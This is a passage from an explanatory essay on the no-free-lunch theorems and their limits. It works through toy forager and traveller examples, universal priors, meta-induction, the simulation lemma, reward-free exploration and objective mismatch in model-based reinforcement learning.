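| Spot 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Average | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The forager who starts at spot 2 wins in three of the four woods by one trial each and loses in the fourth by three trials. The wins and losses balance only if we weight them by size. So if we apply the report's four readings to search methods, the theorem guarantees a tie on average and in the worst case, but one method can still do better than another on most problems.

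Wolpert and Macready call such asymmetries "head-to-head minimax distinctions". They proved that these can occur, but said nobody knew how common or large they are.

### Closed under permutation

Search methods also perform equally over some sets much smaller than the set of all possible problems, so it isn't enough to object that the theorem covers far more problems than anyone faces. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved a "sharpened" theorem that identifies exactly which sets these are. All methods perform equally over a set of equally likely objective functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, which means that reassigning any function's scores among the options always gives a function that is also in the set.

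The four woods with a single 1 form a closed set, because moving the 1 always produces another of the four. If we remove the wood with mushrooms at spot 4, the set is no longer closed, and different search orders no longer perform equally well. Searching in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 now takes 2 trials on average, while searching in the reverse order takes 3.

When a set isn't closed, the theorem guarantees only that some methods differ on some measure of performance. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) note in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that methods may still tie on a particular measure.

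Closed sets are rare. Reassigning scores never changes how many spots score 1, so a closed set has to contain all or none of the functions in each row of the first table. The table's five rows give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty closed sets, out of 2¹⁶ − 1 = 65,535 non-empty sets. With eight spots, 511 out of about 10⁷⁷ are closed. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint conclude that someone who cares about only a randomly chosen set of the possible functions can almost certainly ignore the theorem.

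That condition is doubtful. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, objects that nobody draws the problems they care about at random from all possible sets. Any particular set would be extremely unlikely in such a draw, including the one we actually face, so we can't use the count to determine whether real problems form a closed set.

Igel and Toussaint also have a better argument, which doesn't depend on chance. In most real problems, some options are neighbours, and neighbours' scores differ by less than the full range of scores. Suppose four spots along a path yield 1, 2, 3 and 4 kilograms of mushrooms in some order, and adjacent spots never differ by more than 2 kilograms. This rules out 12 of the 24 possible orders, those with the best and worst spots side by side. The remaining 12 are not closed under permutation, because rearranging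 the yields in any of them can put 1 and 4 next to each other. The same argument works for any limit on the difference between neighbours that is smaller than the full range of scores.

When the condition is broken, some plans work better than others. Over all 24 orders, every plan takes an average of 2.5 trials to find the 4-kilogram spot. With the limit on steepness, a forager who tries the two middle spots first takes an average of 2.83 trials. A forager who knows about the limit can start at one end of the path and skip the next spot if the end yields only 1 kilogram. The best plan of this kind takes an average of 2 trials. A forager who doesn't know about the limit but happens to try both ends first takes an average of 2.17, so a method can also suit a problem by luck.

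A limit on the number of local minima has the same effect. A local minimum is an option that scores lower than all its neighbours. If we assume that no realistic problem has the maximum possible number of local minima, we rule out some rearrangements of the scores and keep others, so the set isn't closed under rearrangement. For strings of zeros and ones in which neighbours differ by one digit, the maximum is half of the strings. Excluding only the functions that reach this maximum is enough to break the tie.

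In *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization*, Sroka (2026) tried all 24 fixed orders of searching four points on the same 16 functions. The results were consistent with the theorem. But when Sroka made new test problems by adding and subtracting the original functions, some orders did consistently better than others. The results of comparing search methods may therefore depend on which test problems were chosen as well as on the methods.

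### Knowledge that doesn't help a searcher

So far, every function in the set has been equally likely. Igel and Toussaint proved more generally that all methods perform equally if and only if functions that are rearrangements of each other are equally likely. In the first table, the rows can have any probabilities, as long as the functions within each row are equally likely.

Suppose mushrooms are rare, so that each spot has a 10% chance of having them regardless of the others. The empty wood is far more likely than the full one, but each of the four woods with a single 1 has the same probability, 7.29%. All methods still tie. Knowing that mushrooms are rare might give the forager good reason to stay at home, but it doesn't help them choose where to look. If mushrooms instead grow in clumps, two neighbouring 1s are more likely than two distant ones. Woods in the same row then have different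 probabilities, and some methods do better than others.

One half of the proof applies the sharpened theorem to each row separately. For the other half, suppose that two functions, f and g, are rearrangements of each other but have different probabilities. One searcher goes through the options in a fixed order, and another uses the rearranged order, so the first sees the same sequence of scores on f as the second sees on g. A searcher gets 1 point for seeing that sequence and 0 for any other. The first searcher's expected reward is the probability of f and the second's is the probability of g, so their expected rewards differ.

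Igel and Toussaint add that a randomly chosen set of probabilities has no chance of meeting their condition. McDermott again replies that nobody chooses the probabilities of real problems at random.

### Predicting unseen cases

David Wolpert published a theorem about learning from data in 1996, before the one about search. According to Martin Sewell's web page *No Free Lunch Theorems*, it shows that no learning method is better than any other until we assume something about the world, provided the data contain no errors and we count a learner's mistakes only on cases outside the data. Sewell traces the idea to David Hume, who argued in 1739–40 that even constant experience gives us no reason to draw conclusions about things we haven't experienced.

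*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version by counting. Suppose the forager has tested nine of the ten kinds of mushroom in a wood, and all nine were edible. Two functions fit these results, one labelling the tenth kind edible and the other labelling it poisonous. In general, if there are n cases, each with one of k possible labels, and we have seen the labels of m cases, then k^(n−m) functions fit what we have seen. For any unseen case and any possible label, exactly k^(n−m−1) of these functions give the case that label.

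Their example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around at 19. An unknown function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and we have to guess where it takes 0. Most people would say 0, but the function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits all three results and takes 0 to 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit, divided evenly among the 19 possible answers.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) argues that the theorem doesn't conflict with the many guarantees statisticians have proved about learning that seem to hold whatever the true function is. Many of these guarantees concern a learner's average error over all cases, including those already in the data. They also hold the true function fixed and average over the data the learner might have seen, whereas a real learner has one set of data and doesn't know the function. Converting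 one kind of result into the other requires assuming probabilities for the possible functions. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that if a learner considers only a small class of functions, theory can guarantee that it will do about as well on new cases as on old ones, but not that any function in the class fits the old ones.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting applies when we use past problems to learn which assumptions work, if we treat each whole problem as a single case. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature is born with a fixed function from numbers to numbers, and survives a day only if its function gives the right answer for that day's number. If the original population contained every possible function in equal proportions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth. They do better only if the population was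 uneven to begin with.

### Choosing the method with the worst record

Cross-validation is a common way to choose among learning methods. We hold back part of the data, train each method on the rest, and keep the method that makes the fewest errors on the held-back part. Wolpert imagines a scientist who uses "anti-cross-validation" and keeps the method with the most errors. Both procedures are rules for turning data into predictions, so both count as learning methods. By the theorem, they do equally well on average over all possible functions.

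Suppose one adviser says that all ten kinds of mushroom are edible, and another says they are all poisonous. After nine kinds turn out to be edible, the first adviser has been right nine times and the second never. Someone who trusts the adviser with the better record will expect the tenth kind to be edible, and someone who trusts the one with the worse record will expect it to be poisonous. Two functions from kinds of mushroom to "edible" or "poisonous" still fit the nine results, and each person is right about the tenth kind under one of them.

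Wolpert doesn't recommend anti-cross-validation, and admits that it is difficult to construct functions on which it outperforms cross-validation. He argues that preferring the algorithm with the better record depends on an undisputed assumption that nobody has managed to state formally.

Wolpert and Macready had found one reason why the required assumption is hard to state. They held the problem fixed and varied the methods. Suppose two methods have each run for a while on the same problem, and we must continue with one. Averaged over all pairs of methods that could have produced these two records, continuing with the better performer is no better than continuing with the worse one. This holds for every problem, so an assumption about problems alone can't justify choosing the better performer. The assumption must also cover how the available methods relate to the problems. Wolpert speculates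 that head-to-head differences, like the one between the two foragers' fixed orders, might eventually supply a justification.

### Are simple worlds likelier?

Wolpert doesn't believe that all functions are equally likely. He uses that assumption as a tool for studying what happens under others. For any probabilities P(f), a method's expected performance is

Σ over f of P(f) × (the method's performance on f)

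The probability P(f) of facing a problem f depends only on the world, and performance on a given f depends only on the method, so overall success depends on how well the method matches P(f). Researchers have spent decades on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Wolpert presumes that their methods now match the kinds of problem they care about.

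But Wolpert denies that we can justify a method just by pointing out that the real world isn't uniform. We have to say which pattern it has. A forager who knows only that mushrooms follow some pattern can't tell whether they grow in clumps, which would favor searching near the last find, or crowd each other out, which would favor searching far from it. Wolpert proves a general version by averaging over all possible ways of assigning probabilities to functions. By symmetry, every function has the same average probability, so all methods again perform equally well on average.

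Many researchers think this requires too much of them. McDermott reports that Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, called the theorem a "myth" with little practical importance, since nobody wants to find the highest point of pure noise. McDermott informally divides functions into a few whose patterns help a search, a few whose patterns mislead it, and a vast majority with no pattern at all. He argues that existing general-purpose methods may already suit the problems people care about. This is reasonable, but it is also an assumption about P(f), which is what Wolpert says the theorem requires.

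Some researchers have tried to state such an assumption precisely. They give each function a probability that depends on how simply one can describe it:

P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K(f))

Here K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces f, so each additional bit halves the probability. This "universal distribution" goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. Everitt and colleagues defend it by supposing that some unknown program generates the problem. If we choose each bit of a program by tossing a coin, short programs come up most often.

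Under this distribution, some methods provably do better than others once there are enough options, because environments that are rearrangements of each other can have different probabilities. For example, in a wood with a million spots and mushrooms at only one of them, "mushrooms at spot 1" takes a shorter program to describe than "mushrooms at spot 729,416", so the two arrangements have different probabilities.

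The gain is limited. Functions with a single 1 are hard to search, because every failure looks the same and so doesn't indicate where the 1 is. But they are all fairly simple. With a million spots, it takes only about 20 bits to specify where the 1 is, compared with about a million bits to specify a typical patternless function. The universal distribution therefore gives these functions a substantial share of the probability, however large the wood is. Everitt and colleagues prove that the expected number of trials needed to find the best option therefore grows in proportion to the number of options, whatever method we use.

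They warn against overstating this, because the constant of proportionality may be tiny. In a related proof about methods a computer can run, a method that takes 100 bits to describe gets a constant of around 2^(−100), so it could be enormously better than random search without contradicting the result. They also note that simplicity helps more with prediction than with search, which requires repeatedly choosing between learning about the function and trying the option that looks best.

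One paper used the universal distribution to argue against Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem for learning. Wolpert replied that the paper assumes one particular prior and shows that some methods do better under it, which he never denied. He added that similar arguments for preferring simple theories can make any method look superior if we redefine the theories suitably.

Ebtekar and colleagues agree that every learner has to start with a bias that doesn't come from data, and that past success can't justify this bias. They also accept that what counts as simple depends on the language we use, since for any set of probabilities we can invent a code that gives the most likely things the shortest names. They favour programs that are short when they can draw on all the languages, software and data the learner already has, rather than trying to find the right language. They prove that a rival can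 predict much better than an ideal learner with this preference only if the rival's code contains information about the answers that the learner couldn't access.

No computer can run the ideal learner exactly, but Ebtekar and colleagues see some evidence that modern neural networks have a similar bias towards simplicity. They note that Goldblum and others have used such a bias to explain why practical networks work. Critics, including Tom Sterkenburg and Daniel Herrmann, dispute whether Solomonoff's approach should be the standard for reasoning from evidence.

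The new guarantee compares the learner with the other methods we could have used, so it still holds when the data come from coin tosses and every method predicts badly. Wolpert is therefore right that nobody has derived a successful method without assuming something about the world. But refusing to prefer simple worlds also requires an assumption. Someone who treats all functions as equally likely is almost certain that the world has no pattern, and has to regard tomorrow's sunrise as no more probable after a lifetime of sunrises than before the first.

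## Do the no-free-lunch theorems apply to an agent that knows its environment?

The no-free-lunch theorems for search describe someone who tries options and sees only their scores. An agent that knows its environment can often work out an option's score before trying it. To see what difference this makes, we can split the objective function f into two steps. The environment g takes each action to an outcome, and the goal U takes each outcome to a score:

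f(action) = U(g(action))

The LessWrong objector let U vary and treated f as unknown. But anyone who knows both g and U also knows f, and only has to find its largest value.

### Four paths out of a village

In an invented example, four paths lead from a village, one each to a lake, a chapel, an inn and a quarry, and each traveller can take only one. To avoid favouring any goal, we give each traveller a random score for each place, independent of their scores for the other places, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely.

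A traveller who knows the paths and their own scores goes to their favourite place and gets the highest of the four scores. Each score has probability x of being at most x, so all four are at most x with probability x⁴. The average of a number between 0 and 1 is the integral of the probability that it exceeds x, so the traveller expects

∫₀¹ (1 − x⁴) dx = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8

With n paths, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1). This is because n random points divide the line from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, and the highest point is one gap below 1.

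A second traveller doesn't know where the paths lead. Any path they take is equally likely to lead to each of the four places, so their expected score is the average, 0.5.

A third traveller trusts a map that is wrong about every path, so they set out for their favourite place and arrive at one of the other three. The map's errors are unrelated to the traveller's tastes, so the traveller is equally likely to reach each of those three. The four scores add up to 2 on average, and the favourite accounts for 0.8. That leaves 1.2 for the other three places, so the traveller expects 1.2/3 = 0.4. With n paths, the expected score is (n/2 − n/(n + 1))/(n − 1) = n/(2(n + 1)), exactly half of what the first traveller expects.

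| Number of paths | Correct map | No map | Map wrong about every path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.495 |

As the number of paths grows, the correct map becomes more valuable and the wrong one does less harm, because following it becomes closer to choosing a path at random. An enemy who knew the traveller's tastes could do much more harm by drawing a map that always led to their least favourite place. With four paths, the traveller would expect only 0.2 from following that map.

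The correct map helps or does no harm whatever the traveller's goal, because it lets them reach their favourite place. Without a map, the traveller gets there a quarter of the time, by luck.

### Why the theorem doesn't apply to the traveller with a map

The example doesn't avoid the theorem by leaving out awkward objective functions. Suppose one traveller scores the lake 0.9, the chapel 0.2, the inn 0.6 and the quarry 0.1. Swapping the scores of the paths to the lake and the chapel gives the objective function of someone else in the same village, who scores the chapel 0.9 and the lake 0.2.

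Every other rearrangement also corresponds to a possible traveller. If π rearranges the actions, then f(π(a)) = U(g(π(a))) = U′(g(a)), where U′ = U∘g∘π∘g⁻¹. The inverse g⁻¹ exists because each path leads to a different place. U′ is another way of scoring the four places, and we allowed every way of scoring them. So the set of functions f that we get by varying the goal in this fixed environment is closed under permutation. Because the scores are independent, rearrangements are also equally likely, which is the condition that Igel and Toussaint proved necessary and sufficient for all search methods to tie. The theorem requires finitely many possible scores, but rounding them to three decimal places would hardly change the figures.

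The theorem therefore applies to any traveller who searches blindly. Suppose such travellers can try several paths, learn only each path's score, and keep the best. The best score they find averages 0.5 after one path, 0.67 after two, 0.75 after three and 0.8 after all four, whatever order they try them in. The traveller with the map expects 0.8 from the first path.

A black-box method has to choose its first path before it has seen any scores, so it starts in the same way whatever the goal. A traveller with the map can choose the first path to suit the goal, so a swimmer takes the path to the lake and a pilgrim takes the path to the chapel. The theorem compares methods whose only input is the scores so far, while this traveller also uses g and U, as does the rationalist whom the LessWrong defender had in mind.

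Another reply is that human goals are far from random, since nearly everybody wants food and company. That would break the tie too, but we would have to give up the claim that understanding helps whatever the goal. The reply based on the map doesn't restrict the goals.

Knowledge helps only if the agent uses it. A traveller who carries a perfect map but tries the paths in alphabetical order still expects 0.5 from the first one. Wolpert and Macready point out that people who know something about a problem but don't build it into their method have no assurance that the method will work. Wolpert adds that people who know an objective function exactly often act as if they didn't, for example by using the same program on every travelling salesman problem.

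The blind searcher's task is hardest when each path leads to a different place, as assumed so far. Suppose instead that paths 1 and 2 both lead to the lake. Every traveller then gives those two paths the same score, so the set of objective functions is no longer closed under permutation. Someone who tries paths 1 and 2 has a best score of 0.5 on average, while someone who tries 1 and 3 averages 0.67. A searcher who knows that two paths end at the same place can therefore search better without knowing what is there. Many different actions in real life have much the same result, so a very incomplete understanding can be useful for a wide range of goals.

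### The work of finding the best action

The traveller only has to compare four numbers, but finding the best action can be hard even with complete knowledge. Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, discusses how to colour the points of a network with as few colours as possible, so that linked points never share a colour. Scheduling exams in as few time slots as possible, so that no student has two at once, is the same problem. Culberson describes five levels of knowledge, which for the exam scheduler would be:

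1. Full knowledge: the scheduler knows which exams clash.
2. Partial knowledge: they know that they are scheduling exams, but learn about clashes only from the results of timetables they submit.
3. Little knowledge: they know that it is a problem whose solutions are easy to check, but not which problem.
4. Almost no knowledge: they know only that a computer with limited memory could work out the scores.
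5. No knowledge: they submit strings of symbols and get scores back.

The no-free-lunch theorem covers the fifth level. Culberson asked whether something similar holds at the fourth, but had no answer. At the first level, the scheduler can calculate an ideal timetable and submit it on the first attempt. The theorem counts only attempts, so by that measure the problem is trivial. But if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, the amount of calculation any method needs in the hardest cases grows faster than any fixed power of the number of exams. Culberson considers this growth a much more severe limit on search programs than the no-free-lunch theorems.

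The hardest cases may be rare in practice. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* notes that real problems often have regularities that make them easier, or have good approximate solutions. For example, finding a protein's lowest-energy shape is one of these hard problems in theory, but some proteins never reach that shape, and living things use proteins that fold reliably. A scheduler can likewise accept a timetable with one more slot than necessary. Even so, the 0.8 in the village example leaves out the effort of working out the best action, so it overstates how much knowledge helps when the calculation is long.

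### Where does the map come from?

Four paths can lead to four different places in 24 ways. Suppose a traveller trusts the same map in all 24 of these environments. The path they take leads to their favourite place, which scores 0.8, in a quarter of the environments, and to places that average 0.4 in the rest. Their average score is therefore 1/4 × 0.8 + 3/4 × 0.4 = 0.5, which is no better than they would do without a map. A traveller who had the correct map in each environment would average 0.8, so an accurate model is valuable even when we average over every environment, but acquiring one is difficult.

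Exploring some of the paths may not help the traveller predict where the rest lead. If each path were equally likely to lead to any of the four places, regardless of where the others led, exploring three wouldn't help predict the fourth, just as knowing that nine kinds of mushroom were edible didn't help predict whether the tenth was. In the original village, the traveller could work out the fourth by elimination, but only because they already knew that no two paths led to the same place.

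Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, stresses that just allowing some environments to be more likely than others doesn't solve this problem. To prefer one way of acquiring a model, we have to assume something about which environments are more likely.

The traveller remembers where the three explored paths led on Monday, but that memory gives accurate knowledge on Tuesday only if the paths still lead to the same places. If they could change overnight in any way, and every way were equally likely, a traveller who remembered Monday's walk would do no better on Tuesday than one who forgot it.

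The claim that understanding helps whatever the goal therefore requires no assumption about goals. But people can acquire that understanding only if the environment has regularities and their methods suit those regularities.

### Everyone lives in the same world

A common reply is that nobody needs a method that works in every possible environment. Arbital argues that our universe is far more ordered than one with its atoms placed at random. A commenter on *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* similarly says that an intelligent system only has to work in this universe. Arbital adds that human intelligence works here, so no theorem can rule out an intelligence that works at least as well.

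This reply is right for comparing two people. Whether person A does better than person C depends on what happens to them in the society they both live in, so A gains no less there even if A's methods would fail completely in a society that doesn't exist.

But sharing a world doesn't give anyone an accurate model of it. If every traveller lived in the same village, where someone had laid out the paths by rolling dice, they would all be equally bad at guessing where an unexplored path led. The explainer *what are the no free lunch theorems* correctly says that the theorems are no obstacle if we start out knowing that the environment has a certain structure, but it doesn't explain how we come to know that.

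An orderly environment can still defeat a particular prediction method. One commenter on *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* recalls trying, at school, to write a sequence of zeros and ones that would always surprise the reader. The commenter began with 1, 0, 0, each time avoiding the digit that the simplest pattern would predict, but lost track because breaking patterns was itself becoming a pattern. To avoid this problem, another commenter suggested taking a particular prediction program and always writing down the digit to which it assigns the lower probability. That program will do worse than chance forever, even though the sequence follows an exact rule and someone who knew the rule could predict every digit.

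Our predictions about bridges and eclipses keep coming true, which is good evidence that we don't live in a world like that, although this argument relies on past success.

### What can past success justify?

As the example of the two mushroom advisers showed, we can't infer anything about the future from a good record if we count all possible worlds equally. Wolpert extends this point to science as a whole. Two universes can produce the same data so far and differ in later experiments, so scientists can't tell from the data they have which of the two they are in.

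Past success can be strong evidence that a forecaster's methods suit the world. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that their methods suit the world, so that their yes-or-no predictions always come true. They give the other 99% to the hypothesis that the world is patternless and they are right half the time. Ten correct predictions in a row are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely under the first hypothesis, so after making them the forecaster should be about 91% confident in it.

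A third hypothesis is that the methods work until today and fail from tomorrow. It predicted the same ten successes, so they support it exactly as much as the first. A forecaster who considered it a thousandth as likely as the first at the start should still do so now. A good record can thus give people strong reason to trust the methods if they already think that regularities tend to last, but not if they think regularities are just as likely to end tomorrow.

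A commenter on *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* suggests planning as if the world has patterns, because if it has none, every policy does equally well. But this argument doesn't cover worlds that reverse our expectations, where relying on patterns does harm. To plan this way, we still have to consider those worlds less likely than worlds where patterns continue.

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz thinks past success can justify more. In *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* (2016), he calls Wolpert's theorem a radicalised version of Hume's scepticism and discusses its apparent conflict with results about "meta-induction", which means relying on whichever available methods have predicted best so far. The simplest version is to follow the one method with the best record. Suppose one guide always says "left", another always says "right", and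 on each of three days exactly one of them is correct. A traveller follows the guide with the better record, choosing "left" when the records are equal. Across the eight possible three-day worlds, the traveller and both guides each average 1.5 correct days, as the theorem requires. But the traveller never finishes more than one day behind the guide who says "left", and finishes two days ahead of that guide if "right" is correct every day.

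Following the leader can do badly over a longer period. If the environment always makes the traveller's chosen guide wrong and the other guide right, the traveller is never correct, while the better guide is correct at least half the time. Under more careful rules, the traveller picks a guide partly at random, favouring those with better records. In the long run, the traveller's average score is then at least nearly as high as the best guide's, whatever the environment does.

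Wolpert accepts such guarantees but denies that they solve Hume's problem. He argues that conventional Bayesian decision theory gives no reason to choose a method based on the head-to-head comparisons they make. He also considers them weak for real science, where researchers compare only a few theories and don't switch between them after every new result. In *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023), Schurz responds to another of Wolpert's criticisms by arguing that meta-induction is not tied to any particular prior.

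Whoever is right about Hume, the guarantee ensures only that a traveller will eventually do about as well as the best guide available. If all the guides are guessing, the traveller will be right only as often as they are.

### Goals that people recognise only when they reach them

So far, the travellers have known what they wanted. Suppose instead that a traveller knows exactly where every path leads but can't tell how much they will like a place until they arrive. The table gives the expected score from a single trip.

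| | Knows what they want | Recognises it only on arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the paths | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Doesn't know the paths | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The map doesn't harm this traveller, but it doesn't help either, because they can't calculate U(g(action)) without knowing U. They are again doing black-box search, much like someone who tries one career after another with no idea what would suit them.

Culberson illustrates blind search with a scene from the film *UHF*, in which a blind man repeatedly twists a Rubik's cube, holds it up to his friend and asks "Is this it?" Suppose he could see and understood perfectly how each twist rearranges the cube, but didn't know which arrangement his friend was waiting for. He could reach any arrangement he liked and avoid repeats. But the cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so at one a second he would need nearly 700 billion years on average to find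 the right one. Choosing arrangements at random, with repeats, would take only about twice as long.

More informative answers would help far more. Culberson imagines the friend saying how many squares of each colour are already on the right face, and calls searching with such partial information "myopic". A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations. If it gives no response until all three digits are right, a thief needs about 500 tries on average. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief can solve the dials one at a time in at most 30 tries. The click only helps a thief who understands that the dials work separately.

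People's tastes also tend to follow patterns, unlike the random scores in the village. A traveller who hated the noise at the inn will probably dislike a fairground too, so knowing what each place is like helps them choose where to go next, even though they can't say what they are looking for. The more accurately they can predict their own reactions, the closer they come to the 0.8 that a traveller who knows what they want gets with the map.

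## How accurate must a model be to serve any goal?

The maps in the last section were right about either every path or none. Real knowledge is usually roughly right, so we also need to know how much an agent loses by trusting a model with small errors. In 2002 the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh proved a limit on that loss, known as the simulation lemma. The limit is the same for every goal, but it grows quickly the further ahead the agent has to plan.

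The lemma concerns an agent that, at each step, takes an action, collects a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state. The environment determines the probability of each next state, and the agent's goal determines the rewards. The agent multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The highest possible total is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

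A world model estimates the probability of each next state. Its error for a given state and action is the sum of the gaps between the estimated and true probabilities of each next state. If a ferry crosses safely 90% of the time and the model estimates 89.5%, its probabilities for a safe crossing and for a failed one are each off by 0.005, so the error is 0.01. Suppose the error is at most ε for every state and action, and the agent knows its own rewards and finds the policy that would be best if the model were true.

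### How small errors add up

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) sets out the standard proof. The first four steps bound the model's error about a single policy, and the fifth bounds the loss from planning with the model.

1. Let V(s) be the total that the policy really earns from state s, and V̂(s) the total it would earn if the model were true. Each is the reward now plus the discounted average of what follows: V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′) and V̂(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P̂(s′ | s) V̂(s′).
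2. If we subtract one from the other, the rewards cancel. We can write what remains as γ Σ (P − P̂) V + γ Σ P̂ (V − V̂).
3. The first sum comes from misjudging the next state. Every V lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so none is more than 1/(2(1 − γ)) from the midpoint. The probability errors add up to zero, so we can measure V from the midpoint without changing the sum. The first term is therefore at most γε/(2(1 − γ)).
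4. The second sum comes from errors further ahead. If D is the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state, this term is at most γD. So D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD, which gives D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²).
5. The model may overrate the policy that the agent chooses by up to D, and underrate the truly best policy by up to D. The agent therefore loses at most 2D:

loss ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the agent loses at most 0.9 points out of 10. With the same model and γ = 0.99, the limit is 99 points out of 100, which guarantees almost nothing. Limiting the loss to 9% of the maximum at γ = 0.99 would require a model about eleven times as accurate.

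The proof assumes nothing about the rewards except that they lie between 0 and 1, so a forager and a poisoner who use the same model get the same guarantee. But the lemma only limits the loss, and doesn't imply that the more accurate of two models leads to better decisions for every goal.

Lobel and Parr show that the standard limit on the planner's loss is higher than necessary. Step 4 adds another ε/2 of misplaced probability at every time step, even when there is none left to misplace. They instead track how much the model's probabilities still overlap with the environment's, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. At ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this reduces the limit from 99 points to about 66.

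Even so, small errors can cause large losses. Suppose a traveller must settle in one of two villages. Each year in a village is worth 1 point until a flood destroys it, and 0 after that. The first village never floods, and the second has a 1% chance of flooding each year. The traveller's model gives both villages a 0.5% chance, so its error is 0.01 in each case, and it rates them as equally good. At γ = 0.99, the first village is worth 100 points and the second about 50, so a traveller who tosses a coin and gets the second loses half the available value. The traveller would be slow to correct the model from experience, because it takes about 300 years of records to be 95% sure of seeing a flood in the second village.

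Since the standard limit grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), some researchers have their programs plan only a few steps ahead inside a learned model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives fewer than ten steps as an example. This keeps errors from piling up, but the program can miss anything that happens after the last step it plans.

### Exploring before the goal is known

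The lemma assumes the agent already has a model. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin and colleagues (2020) studied how much experience an agent needs to build one before it knows its goal. The agent first explores an unknown environment without rewards and records what happens. It then receives a goal, possibly one chosen to expose gaps in its records, and must find a nearly optimal policy without exploring further.

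In their method, the agent first learns policies for reaching each state, as if reaching that state were its only goal. It then follows policies picked at random from this collection and records the results. It estimates the probability of each next state by counting outcomes in these records. Once it has a real goal, it plans with the estimates.

The model doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. If no policy can reach a state with a probability above one in a million, the agent will have hardly any records of that state. But as long as rewards stay between 0 and 1, no goal can depend much on it either. (If a goal could assign the state a reward of a million, this argument would fail.)

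Jin and colleagues proved that preparing for every goal takes about S times as much exploration as preparing for one known goal, where S is the number of states. An agent with a known goal only has to estimate how good each action's consequences are on average, whereas an agent preparing for any goal has to know how likely each consequence is. Their proof uses a state from which every action leads to one of many other states with almost equal probabilities. Since those states can have any values under a future goal, the agent has to learn how far each probability deviates from equality.

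Ridel and Cohen (2026) later proved, in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, that an existing method for serving every goal is the best possible, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, did the same for an agent that must be ready for every goal on a list of M possible goals. In the table, A is the number of actions, H is the number of steps in each attempt, and d is how far the final policy may fall short of the best one.

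| Goals to prepare for | Attempts needed, apart from constants and smaller factors |
|---|---|
| One known goal | H³SA/d² |
| A list of M known goals | H³SA × log M/d² |
| Every possible goal | H³S²A/d² |

With 1,000 states, preparing for a million listed goals multiplies the work by about 14, while preparing for every possible goal multiplies it by about 1,000. Once the logarithm of the number of listed goals reaches the number of states, adding more goals doesn't increase the work, because the agent already needs to know the whole environment.

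The agent may not need to see the list of possible goals while it explores. According to *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), it can match the figure for one goal if the list is fixed and of moderate size. That result required d to be very small, a condition that Ridel and Cohen relaxed.

People with ordinary human goals can therefore share much of what they learn about their environment with little extra effort. Preparing for goals that nobody has takes far more effort. These results all assume a finite number of separate states, and most real environments have far too many to visit one by one.

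### When better predictions lead to worse plans

The simulation lemma requires a small error for every state and action, but researchers usually train a model to reduce its average error on the data they have. A model can therefore have a small average error and still fail for some goals. Suppose a map is right about 999 paths out of 1,000 but marks the last one, which ends in a bog, as leading to gold. Everyone who uses the map to look for gold walks into the bog, though someone using it to look for a chapel comes to no harm.

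A planner searches for the plan its model rates highest, so it tends to find plans whose results the model overestimates. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) warns that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model makes mistakes. But an inaccurate model can be harmless if the agent never acts in a way that exposes the model's errors.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a planner earns more reward when its model predicts the next state more accurately. They trained 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot, both in simulation. Planners tended to earn more with more accurate models when accuracy was measured on data from expert performances, but there was no clear relationship when it was measured on data covering the full range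 of states.

The researchers also deliberately made a model worse for planning. They started with a model that let the planner score 176 on the cart task, and altered only its last layer, which held about 1% of its parameters. The planner's score fell to 98, while the model's predictions on the test data improved slightly. This proves that a model can predict slightly better yet lead to much worse planning, but not that ordinary training often produces such models.

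As a partial remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to data close to an ideal performance. This helped when data was scarce. But when all the training data came from very near it, the planner did worse, because the model couldn't predict what would happen after a small slip. The method also requires knowing the ideal performance in advance, and an agent with a new problem doesn't know it.

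### Models made for one purpose

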